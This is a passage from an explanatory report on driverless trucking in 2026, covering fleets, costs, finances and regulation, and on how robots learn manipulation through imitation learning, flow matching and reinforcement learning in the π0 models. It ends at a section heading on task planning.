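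Kodiak removed the driver earlier than Aurora did, but away from the highway. Since December 2024 its system has driven trucks with nobody in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions, which delivers sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin. Atlas had 37 of these trucks by the end of September 2026, according to Wallace's *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), and Kodiak expected the number to reach the mid-40s by the end of the year.

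Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that the Atlas trucks had logged more than 40,000 hours by the end of June. Aurora's 440,000 miles would take about 7,000 hours at highway speed, so Kodiak has several times as much driverless operating time. But most of Kodiak's hours were on unpaved roads with little other traffic, where a truck can usually just stop if its software can't determine what to do.

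Kodiak's highway trucks still carried an observer in September 2026. They were completing deliveries between Dallas and Houston, including the surface streets at each end, without the observer taking control. This 219-mile stretch will be Kodiak's first driverless highway route, and its trucks have driven more than 3.5 million miles there under supervision since 2019. Kodiak planned to begin driverless service with five trucks for IKEA's supply business before the end of the year.

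Kodiak considered 84 percent of its safety case complete in February and 99 percent in early November. The last percentage point may take longer than its size suggests, because the remaining work included verifying the primary and backup controls and validating the simulations. Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the highway launch as approaching on 1 December. A launch in the final days of December would meet the company's date but add very few driverless miles in 2026.

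Kodiak also opened two supervised freight routes in the third quarter. One runs between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, for the carrier Charger (Guthrie 2026, *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*). The other connects Fresno and Los Angeles.

Volvo supplies trucks to two competing developers, Aurora and Waabi. In October 2026 Volvo and Waabi began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for a logistics company called Warp, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reports that the trucks deliver straight to other companies' facilities, which avoids transferring the trailer to a human driver for the last few miles. The trucks probably had a person aboard, since Volvo did not plan to run the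 same model driverless with Aurora's system until the first quarter of 2027.

PlusAI and Torc both aim to launch driverless trucks in 2027. Torc belongs to Daimler Truck, and PlusAI works with Traton, which owns International. Both intend to have truck makers install the driving system on the production line. This takes longer to start than having a company like Roush modify finished trucks, but it should make it easier to build them in large numbers.

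In a 2025 demonstration, Bot Auto, a Houston start-up, sent a truck between two freight hubs with nobody aboard and no remote help.

The Swedish company Einride builds electric trucks that have no cab and runs them at low speed over short, fixed routes. In November 2026, Einride (2026) reported $167 million in contracted annual recurring revenue, up from $95 million in June. This figure is a poor measure of driverless trucking because it counts signed contracts before they produce revenue, and because much of Einride's business uses electric trucks with human drivers.

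### Mines, ports and Chinese roads

Driverless trucks are well established outside public roads. The mining company Rio Tinto began using them at its iron ore mines in Western Australia in 2008. China now has some of the largest sites. In May 2025 the state-owned power company Huaneng put 100 electric driverless trucks to work at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Driverless vehicles also move containers at several Chinese ports, including Tianjin and Ningbo.

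Mine operators, unlike highway operators, can keep pedestrians out, tell every human driver how to behave near driverless trucks, and fit every other vehicle with a transmitter that reports its position. Seventeen years passed between Rio Tinto's first driverless trucks and Aurora's first driverless deliveries, so success at a closed site is weak evidence that success on highways will soon follow.

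On Chinese highways, most trucks sold with self-driving systems still have a driver. Pony.ai, which also operates robotaxis, has been testing convoys in which a human drives the first truck and several automated trucks follow. The lead driver makes the hardest decisions about the road ahead, so the following trucks mainly have to keep their distance and handle cars that cut in. If regulators allow the following trucks to run without anyone on board, one driver could move three or four loads, but the carrier would have to find several loads going the same way at the same time.

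### What a driverless mile costs

Aurora sells its system in two ways. It either owns and insures the truck and charges for the whole haul, aiming for more than $2 a mile, or the carrier buys and manages the truck and pays Aurora a subscription of more than $0.85 a mile for the driving. Aurora plans to move customers to the subscription from 2027. These figures come from *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

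The American Transportation Research Institute, which the trucking industry funds, estimated that running a truck cost $2.26 a mile in 2024. Drivers' wages and benefits made up almost exactly $1.00 of this, and truck and trailer payments about $0.39. A subscription at $0.85 a mile would therefore cost $0.15 a mile less than a driver.

Driverless trucks could also save money by running longer hours. US rules let a trucker drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which takes roughly 17 hours at an average of 60 mph. One human driver needs about 27 hours, including the rest. A driverless truck needs about 17 hours plus a fuel stop, so it can start its next load sooner.

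Suppose a human-driven truck covers 100,000 miles a year and a driverless one covers 200,000. If the truck payments are fixed each year, the extra miles halve their cost per mile. If instead the truck wears out twice as fast, so the carrier has to replace it twice as often, the extra miles save almost nothing. The table shows the range between these two cases.

| Cost per mile, at 2024 prices | Human driver | Aurora subscription |
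|---|---|---|
| Driving | $1.00 | $0.85 |
| Truck and trailer payments | $0.39 | $0.20 to $0.39 |
| Fuel, repairs, insurance and other costs | $0.87 | $0.87 |
| Total | $2.26 | $1.92 to $2.11 |

The saving of 7 to 15 percent is attractive in a business with thin profit margins, but it would not sharply lower the price of freight. According to Fung, the price of diesel rose 62 percent between late February and mid-October 2026. That would add about $0.30 a mile to both columns, so the saving would be the same in dollars but a smaller share of the total cost. The table leaves out any fuel that smoother driving may save.

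Short routes can easily lose money. If a carrier pays a local driver $100 to take the trailer to and from the highway, that adds $0.42 a mile to a 240-mile trip between Dallas and Houston, which is more than the whole saving. On the Phoenix route it adds only $0.10. This gives developers a good reason to open longer routes, as Aurora has, and to want their trucks to drive all the way to the customer's door.

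The advantage is larger for urgent freight. Carriers that can't wait for a driver to sleep use two drivers who take turns, which roughly doubles the trip's labour cost. A driverless truck could match their speed for $0.85 a mile. Urgent long-distance loads are therefore the most likely to go driverless first, though they are a small part of the market.

All of these savings depend on a price that Aurora set while it was losing money on every part of the business. They don't measure what Aurora spends to provide the service, including hardware, remote assistance and roadside rescue.

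### Revenue, losses and the size of the fleet

Neither of the two leading companies, Aurora and Kodiak, is close to covering its costs. The figures below cover the second quarter of 2026 for Aurora and the third quarter for Kodiak.

| | Aurora | Kodiak |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 million | $3 million |
| Loss | $270 million (net) | $50.4 million (operating) |
| Cash used | $225 million | $38 million |
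| Cash and investments remaining | Nearly $1.2 billion | $114 million |

Aurora expected revenue of $14 million to $16 million for the whole of 2026, most of which had to come in the second half. It said that 200 trucks would bring in about $80 million a year once they were all running, which is $400,000 a truck, or 200,000 miles a year at $2 a mile. To reach that, almost every truck would have to drive more than three times as far as the average American truck. In October Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 pace, according to the headline of FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If that pace is the $80 million, the forecast for 2027 is about $200 million.

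Aurora's revenue per truck will fall when customers move to subscriptions, because they will pay for the truck and its fuel themselves. At $0.85 a mile and 200,000 miles a year, Aurora would earn $170,000 a year from each truck. The company was using cash at a rate of about $900 million a year. It would need about 5,300 subscribed trucks to cover that, even if each additional truck cost nothing to support.

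Kodiak has a similar goal of 5,000 trucks and more than $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2029, and aims to stop using up cash that year. Its targets for 2027 and 2029 imply annual revenue of $250,000 and $200,000 a truck. That is plausible, since Kodiak earned about $2.5 million in the third quarter, excluding a one-off defence payment, or roughly $270,000 a year for each Atlas truck, although some of that came from supervised highway freight.

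Kodiak's difficulty is growing from 37 trucks to 5,000 before its money runs out. It expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the fourth quarter. At that rate, its $114 million would last less than nine months, so it will have to raise more well before the end of 2027, when it hopes to have 200 driverless trucks in service. Aurora's reserves would last a little over 15 months.

Customers have shown interest, but few have made firm commitments. Hirschbach Motor Lines agreed in April 2026 to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028, but through a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not binding. Aurora also cited customer interest in thousands of trucks. Kodiak's agreement with the carrier DTL covers only 75 trucks but is binding. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, believed it was the first publicly announced binding agreement for long-haul driverless trucks.

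The United States has about three million tractor-trailers. The 200 driverless trucks Aurora is targeting would be about one in 15,000 of them, and would drive 40 million miles a year, about 0.02 percent of the national total of nearly 200 billion. Even if 1,000 were built each year, they would make up less than half a percent of US heavy-truck sales, which usually exceed 200,000 a year. A fleet that started at 200 trucks and doubled every year would take about 11 years to reach 400,000, roughly the number of long-haul drivers. If each truck did the work of two drivers, the fleet could match them in perhaps 10 years.

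### State and federal rules

States decide who may drive on their roads, and the federal government regulates vehicles and trucking companies that cross state lines. Texas has attracted most of the developers, partly because it made driverless operation legal in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own restrictions. Under a stricter law passed in 2025, companies need authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. To get it, they must certify that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. They must also give emergency services instructions for dealing with a truck with nobody in it. The state does not run its own driving test.

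Most other states also permit driverless trucks. California was the most important exception, because Los Angeles and Long Beach form the country's busiest container port complex. A driverless truck could carry a load from Texas across New Mexico and Arizona, but a human would have to drive it from the California border.

California opened its roads to automated heavy trucks in 2026. A company must test with a driver aboard, then without one, before it can apply to run a driverless commercial service. The state's April 2025 draft rules required 500,000 test miles at each testing stage, which would take ten trucks about six months per stage if each drove 100,000 miles a year. The permit Kodiak AI (2026) announced in August is for the first stage, so its trucks between Fresno and Los Angeles need a driver aboard. Aurora had applied for the same permit by late July.

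The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, opposes the change on grounds of both safety and jobs. The safety argument is stronger for trucks than for robotaxis, because trucks have a much shorter driverless record. The union had backed bills requiring a trained person aboard every heavy automated truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two of them, in 2023 and 2024. It has since taken the dispute to court, so California's decision may not be final.

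Driverless trucks have also run into trouble with a seemingly minor federal rule, which requires the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to set out three warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, some as far as 200 feet away. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do that. A company could send someone from a nearby base, but not to every point on a 600-mile route within ten minutes.

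Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration in 2023 to let them use flashing lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024, saying they had not shown that the lights were as safe, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a temporary waiver. The agency's original objection had some merit, because triangles placed well behind a truck warn drivers who can't yet see it around a bend. On a straight road, lights that come on immediately may be better than triangles put out ten minutes later.

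### How far ahead Waymo is

Waymo's robotaxis are further along than any of these trucks. The company had roughly 3,000 cars at the end of 2025 and was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. Its total driverless mileage grew from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 271 million in June 2026, or about 16 million a month. At that rate, Waymo's fleet covers Aurora's total of 440,000 miles in less than a day.

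Waymo also needed more than five years to grow to that size after starting its first public driverless service in 2020, and Alphabet paid for most of it. Aurora and Kodiak are trying to go from a few dozen trucks to thousands in three or four years with far less money. They do have some advantages, since a freight company can buy hundreds of trucks in a single contract and one highway route can carry a lot of freight, whereas a robotaxi company has to cover most of a city before it is useful to many passengers.

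Highways have been difficult even for Waymo. It didn't open freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area until November 2025, and it pulled back from freeways in May 2026. Waymo could keep operating on surface streets while it worked on the problem, but a long-haul trucking company that had to leave the highway would lose almost all of its business.

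## How robots learn to handle objects

The world's factories have more than four million industrial robots, and most still repeat programmed movements. A technician guides the arm to each position once and saves the position, and the arm can then return there for years, to within a small fraction of a millimetre. At jobs such as welding car bodies, a programmed arm is faster and more consistent than any person.

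The arm relies on clamps and feeders to put every part in the expected place. With cameras, the placement can be a little less exact, because software can find a known part on a conveyor and shift the programmed movement to match. But engineers have to describe the part's shape in advance, which is easy for a metal bracket and close to impossible for a shirt.

Some researchers programmed robots to fold cloth anyway. In 2010 a team at Berkeley wrote software that found the corners of a towel in camera images, and their robot folded all 50 of the unfamiliar towels it was given. The robot took about 25 minutes per towel. Folding a shirt would have required new rules for sleeves and collars.

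Shirt folding has since become a standard test for robots that learn. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, has published unusually detailed accounts of how its robots do it.

### From demonstrations to a policy

A typical folding robot has two arms mounted at a table, each with a simple two-fingered gripper. One camera points down at the table, and each wrist has its own. An operator teleoperates the robot by moving a second pair of arms, whose movements it copies. The system records 50 examples a second, so a three-minute fold produces 9,000. The operator then repeats the fold with another shirt.

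*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's first general model. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 hours of such recordings, roughly five years of full-time work for one operator, covering 68 tasks on seven kinds of robot. They then trained it further on individual tasks, using about five hours of demonstrations for the simplest and 100 or more for the hardest.

Training a policy to reproduce recorded actions is called imitation learning. If o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction and a is the action the operator took, training looks for the network weights θ that maximise

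E[log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)],

where π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy gives to the operator's action and E is the average over all the recordings. In other words, training adjusts the network until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way. Nothing in the formula measures whether the shirt ends up folded.

### Compounding error

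The main weakness of plain imitation is compounding error. Suppose the robot grips a sleeve a few centimetres from where the operators always gripped it, and the cloth bunches up in a way that appears nowhere in the recordings. The policy's next action is likely to be worse than usual, which leaves the shirt in a state even less like anything in the training data.

Suppose a robot's policy makes a mistake with a small probability p at each of T steps and, in the worst case, never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about pt, so the expected number of wrong steps is about pT²/2. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples that number. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the expected number would be only pT.

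Robots therefore need examples of recovery. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the classic method, called DAgger, in 2011. It runs the learner's policy, asks an expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, and adds the answers to the training data. Robot developers often use a simpler version, in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail.

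Imperfect demonstrations also help, because they usually show the operator recovering from the mistake, such as by picking up a fumbled sleeve. Black and colleagues trained π0 first on varied recordings of uneven quality, then on polished ones. They found that a policy trained only on the polished recordings was brittle and did not reliably recover from mistakes.

### Predicting actions in chunks

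Making fewer decisions also reduces compounding error. A 200-second fold at 50 actions a second involves 10,000 actions. If the policy chose each one separately and one choice in a thousand were bad, almost every fold would include at least one bad choice.

π0 instead predicts a chunk of 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. On most robots it carries out the first 25 and then looks again, so it makes only 400 decisions in 200 seconds. At the same error rate, it would get through all of them without a mistake about 67 percent of the time. The real benefit is smaller, because a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single action.

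Chunks also give a large network time to run. π0 takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to process the images and produce a chunk, but a robot running at 50 actions a second needs a new action every 20 milliseconds.

The drawback is that the robot moves for half a second without reacting to anything it sees. This rarely matters for a shirt on a table, but it would matter a great deal if a glass started to slip.

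### Flow matching

There are often several good ways to continue a task. An operator might fold the left sleeve first on one shirt and the right sleeve first on the next. A network trained to predict a single movement with the smallest squared error would average the two and reach for the middle of the shirt. The policy has to be able to produce either movement without blending them.

Flow matching solves this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them:

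A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network v_θ sees the mixture and the robot's observations o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E‖v_θ(A_τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

(The π0 paper prints the difference as ε − A, but its procedure for generating actions needs the sign used here.)

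If a joint's demonstrated angle is 30 degrees and the noise value is 10 degrees, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 15 degrees and the correct prediction is +20 degrees. Three-quarters of the path remains, so adding three-quarters of 20, or 15 degrees, brings the angle from 15 degrees to 30.

When the robot is running there is no demonstration to aim for. The policy starts with fresh noise and takes ten small steps in whatever direction the network predicts:

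A_(τ+0.1) = A_τ + 0.1 × v_θ(A_τ, o)

At first the noise could become a movement for either sleeve, so the predicted direction lies between the two movements. After a few steps the result is closer to one movement, and the remaining steps complete it. Diffusion, an older method that many other robot policies use, also turns noise into actions, but it learns to remove the noise a little at a time and often needs more steps.

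### Inside π0

π0 is a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a network that has already learned to interpret images and text. Its inputs are two or three camera images, a written instruction such as "fold the shirt", and the robot's joint angles. It has two main parts.

The larger part, called the backbone, is PaliGemma, an open Google model with three billion parameters, already trained on images and text from the web. The smaller part is an action module with 300 million parameters that starts untrained. It takes the backbone's internal results as input and uses flow matching to generate the chunk of actions. Keeping this module small saves time because it is the only part that has to run ten times for each chunk. Those ten steps together take 27 milliseconds, less than one pass through the backbone.

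The same network can control several kinds of robot. It always outputs 18 numbers per action, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that goes up and down. For a robot with fewer joints, the unused numbers are set to zero.

In the basic shirt test, the researchers laid five T-shirts flat on a table and gave π0 two attempts at each, with about five minutes per attempt. They reported nearly perfect results. With only ten attempts, however, even a perfect score would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a policy that fails about a quarter of the time.

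Starting from a bin of crumpled laundry was much harder. After extra training, π0 earned more than half the available points on this and several other long tasks, such as packing eggs and assembling a cardboard box. The points include partial credit, so a robot that picked up and flattened a shirt but never folded it would score two out of four.

π0 also clearly outperformed two earlier open models, OpenVLA and Octo, that the researchers trained on the same recordings. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so some of its disadvantage probably came from the lack of chunks.

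### Unfamiliar homes

Most early tests took place in rooms much like those in the training data. For the next model, *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 hours of demonstrations from wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes and combined them with much more data from other robots and the web.

π0.5 also breaks a long job into pieces. Told to clean the kitchen, it first writes a short instruction for itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for that step. If s is the short instruction, the probability of a plan and its actions is

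π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, s).

The actions depend on the original request only through s, the chosen next step, so a robot that picks the wrong step will do the wrong thing, however well it moves.

The training method also changed. In the first stage, the researchers converted actions into text-like symbols, because the network learns faster that way. In the second, they added the flow-matching module and minimised the sum of the symbol-prediction error and ten times the flow-matching error.

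They tested the robot in three real homes that it had never seen. Its tasks were to put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. It had ten trials per task and usually completed most of the steps. They also built mock homes to measure how much the variety of training homes mattered. Performance generally rose as they increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104. With 104, the robot did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. The number of trials is again small, but the comparison is good evidence that a robot can learn to work in a new home without demonstrations from it.

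### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot that learns by imitation can at best be about as good as its demonstrations, and people are slow when they operate robots remotely. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit by letting the robot practise and making it more likely to repeat actions that led to good results.

Learning by practice used to take enormous amounts of robot time. QT-Opt, a Google system from 2018, learned only to pick things up, from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that could already attempt the whole task, and needed only hundreds of attempts.

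In each cycle of their method, the robot attempts the task many times, sometimes with an operator stepping in to correct it, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, called a value function, then learns to estimate from the scene how many steps remain until the task is finished. It gives very low values to situations that lead to failure.

The value function helps judge individual actions within a long attempt. Suppose it estimates that 4,000 steps remain. Fifty steps later, an average robot would have 3,950 left. If the estimate is now 3,900, the robot is 50 steps ahead of what was expected, and this difference is called the advantage. If the robot has dropped the sleeve and the estimate has risen to 4,300, the advantage is −350.

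The researchers label each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, but count all human corrections as positive. They then train the policy on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. The policy learns to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and when it is running, they set the label to positive so that it produces good ones. Two standard alternatives, trained on the same data, completed far fewer folds per hour.

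The table shows how much practice each task took. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Over 90% success; throughput up 50% |
| Folding varied clothes, tested on button-up shirts | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
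| Making a double espresso | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Over 90% success; throughput more than doubled |
| Assembling a box | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 90% success at folding and labelling; throughput doubled |

The robots practiced relatively little. Each T-shirt attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so a round of 300 attempts took at most 17 hours of robot time, split among four robots. In a separate test, the researchers tried to correct one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time.

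Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. But people still had to judge the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene between practice attempts, which is manageable for a few tasks but would take a lot of labour for thousands.

### The models of 2026

π∗0.6 had to practise each task separately and ended up with a specialist for each. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, put these skills into a single model with about five billion parameters. They trained it on the specialists' attempts, ordinary demonstrations, failures and videos of people, and labelled robot attempts with their speed, their quality and any mistakes. When the robot is running, they ask for fast, top-quality work without mistakes.

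The researchers trained versions of the model on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of their laundry demonstrations, and on all of them. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving the model when it was trained with labels, but could make it worse when it was trained without them.

π0.7 can also receive a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A world model, which predicts how a scene will look after given actions, generates the picture. It runs on four data-centre chips and takes 1.25 seconds, during which the robot keeps moving.

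In the most impressive test, π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80 percent of trials with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used to collect laundry data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The model matched skilled people using an awkward, unfamiliar machine, but almost any adult folding a shirt by hand would do better than either.

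π0.7 is less reliable on new tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 percent on tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the researchers then used those spoken instructions to train it to do the task without help.

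It is hard to be sure that any task is new to a model trained on so much data. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a long search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material from another laboratory. These examples were quite different from what the robot did in the test, so the model still combined skills in a new way.

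Physical Intelligence has since let outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, published a broader test in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 percent. π0.5 was tested in three homes, so this test is better evidence about homes in general, though Figure ran it itself.

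Other developers have published fewer comparable results. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, also plans in words before it moves. Generalist, an American start-up, reported in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of handling data, 27 times as much as π0 had, but it published mostly prediction errors and few success rates for whole tasks. In China, AgiBot trained its GO-1 model on more than a million demonstrations and reported in 2025 that the model succeeded on complex tasks more than 60 percent of the time. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of language models, are also moving into robotics, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

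These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each chose its own tasks and its own definition of success. The choice of test can greatly affect the score. On the MolmoSpaces benchmark, π0.5 scored only 20.5 percent, and a version that another company had shrunk by 60 percent scored 30.8 percent.

### Why simulation works better for walking

A robot can also practise in simulation, where nothing breaks and many copies can run at once. This has worked extremely well for walking. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot, all running on one graphics chip, to train it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20. The policy then worked on the real robot.

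A simulator never matches reality exactly, so developers vary the friction, weights and motor strengths at random during training. A policy that works across all of these variations will probably work with the real values too.

Walking suits this method for several reasons. The robot touches the world at only a few points, its feet. It can walk using mainly its joint angles and a sense of balance, which are both easy to simulate. Any surface it walks on has to support its weight, so the simulation gets the average force on the feet right even if the simulated ground is a little too hard or soft. One goal, moving at the requested speed without falling, covers almost everything the robot has to learn.

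Handling objects has few of these advantages. When a gripper pushes a stiff plug into a socket, a one-millimetre error can change the force by tens of newtons, which may determine whether the plug slides in or jams. A simulated shirt needs thousands of connected points to bend realistically, and its layers rub against each other as well as against the fingers. The simulated images also have to look right, because the policy uses them to find the edge of a sleeve. Developers also need a new simulated scene and definition of success for each task.

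In the best-known attempt at difficult handling, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation in 2019 to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The real hand completed 60 percent of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20 percent of the hardest ones. A cube is much easier to simulate than a shirt because it is rigid and always the same shape. Developers use simulation for grasping rigid objects and for cheap testing, but the π0 models learned their handling skills mainly from real robots.

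### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks most developers are collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, which videos and most robot demonstrations don't record.

The palm and fingers of a human hand have about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks cited an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it. When researchers numbed her fingertips, the task took her about four times as long, although she could still see and move her hands normally.

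He also argued that more data alone won't fill the gap. In his view, deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture each one and convert it into a form computers could use. Nobody has done this for touch. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

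The strongest evidence against his view is that robots can already handle objects without a sense of touch. The robots that learned to fold laundry and make espresso in the π∗0.6 experiments had only cameras and measurements of their joint and gripper positions. To make espresso, they had to press down the ground coffee and lock its holder into the machine, both of which take controlled force.

Those robots may also get some information about force indirectly, because their motors push harder the further a joint is from its commanded position. If the policy commands a gripper to close and the gripper stops halfway, it is probably holding something. This signal is much cruder than a fingertip's sense of touch, since it doesn't show where on the finger the object is or whether it has begun to slip.

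Developers can also add the missing sensors. Researchers have built soft fingertips containing cameras that photograph how an object dents the surface, and Figure put touch sensors in the fingertips of the humanoid it introduced in October 2025. Brooks could fairly reply that developers would still have to collect thousands of hours of touch recordings, ideally from operators who can feel what the robot feels, and that the recordings they already have would be of limited use.

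Brooks is probably right that touch matters for matching a human hand, but results since 2024 show that robots can do more without it than one would expect from his argument. How much more is still unclear, because developers choose tasks that their robots have a chance of learning. Folding a shirt depends mostly on things a camera can see. Buttoning one would be a better test of his argument, because the fingers cover both the button and the hole just as they meet.

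## What carries over from language and video models to robots and trucks

Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and robots and trucks can use some of that progress. A robot whose policy starts from a model trained on web images and text may already be able to name objects and break a job into steps. It may also benefit from skills that developers recorded on other robots, or from video that shows what happens when someone pushes, pours or drops something. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

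### Knowledge of objects and instructions

Google DeepMind published the first convincing evidence that abilities learned from web data carry over to robots. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took large models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them to write robot movements as text. They divided each kind of movement into 256 levels, so a short string of whole numbers specified how far the arm should move, how it should turn and how wide its gripper should open. They mixed recordings from 13 robots, collected over 17 months in an office kitchen, with the original web data so that the models would keep their earlier abilities.

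In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better on familiar tasks than RT-1, an earlier and much smaller Google policy. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often. On commands that required knowledge missing from the robot recordings, such as "move the coke can to the person with glasses", the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

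RT-2 could put a strawberry in the correct bowl even though its robot recordings didn't include that task, but it used picking and placing motions learned from those recordings and gained no new movements from the web.

RT-1 and RT-2 differ in size and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. A better test is to train the same network twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) did this with a five-billion-parameter version of RT-2. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did it in simulation with several newer models, including PaliGemma, the backbone of π0. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, tested a real robot that poured water into a mug.

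| Test | Source | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, skills recorded only on other robots | O'Neill and colleagues | 0% | 48.7% |
| Real robot, new objects, backgrounds and rooms | O'Neill and colleagues | 1% | 47% |
| Simulated arm, average tasks completed out of five (PaliGemma) | Zhang and colleagues | 1.13 | 3.51 |
| Simulated arm, four tabletop tasks (PaliGemma) | Zhang and colleagues | 14.5% | 55.3% |
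| Real robot, pouring water, score out of 1 | *Data Scaling Laws* | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The differences are large, but a big network trained from random weights is a weak baseline, because billions of weights are hard to train on a modest number of robot recordings. A smaller network designed for the job might do considerably better.

Much of the benefit seems to come from better vision. The water-pouring robot used DINOv2, a network trained on images without any text. Zhang and colleagues also found that control got much worse when they kept the vision part of a model fixed during robot training. PaliGemma's average fell from 3.51 completed tasks to 0.50. Keeping the model's word embeddings fixed, the numbers that represent individual words, made almost no difference. They didn't test keeping the rest of the language network fixed, so it may still matter.

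Models that do better on ordinary image-and-text tests are not reliably better at controlling robots. Zhang and colleagues compared nine models on three sets of simulated tasks. General ability correlated strongly with control on one set (0.84) but weakly and negatively on the other two (−0.36 and −0.19). On one of those two, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for one with about 30 billion. Nine models are too few for precise correlations, but the results are a good reason not to assume that each new language model will improve robots by a similar amount.

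Extra training on questions about robots didn't make models better at controlling them. After one round of this training, a model scored 60 percent higher on the questions but slightly lower on control. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining all of a model's weights before robot training can weaken the knowledge that makes the model useful. Adjusting a small set of added weights was more reliable, and including robot recordings at that stage improved the results further.

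Pretraining helps least with precision, force and speed. In the simulated tests, all nine models handled a spoon successfully more than 70 percent of the time, but seven of them failed to stack one cube on another in all 24 attempts. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the models received only one low-resolution image and no joint positions. Still, web pictures and text contain almost no information about how hard to grip or push. Large models are also slow. The biggest version of RT-2 could output only one to three actions a second, which is why later designs such as π0 generate movements in chunks with a smaller module.

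### Planning a task in steps

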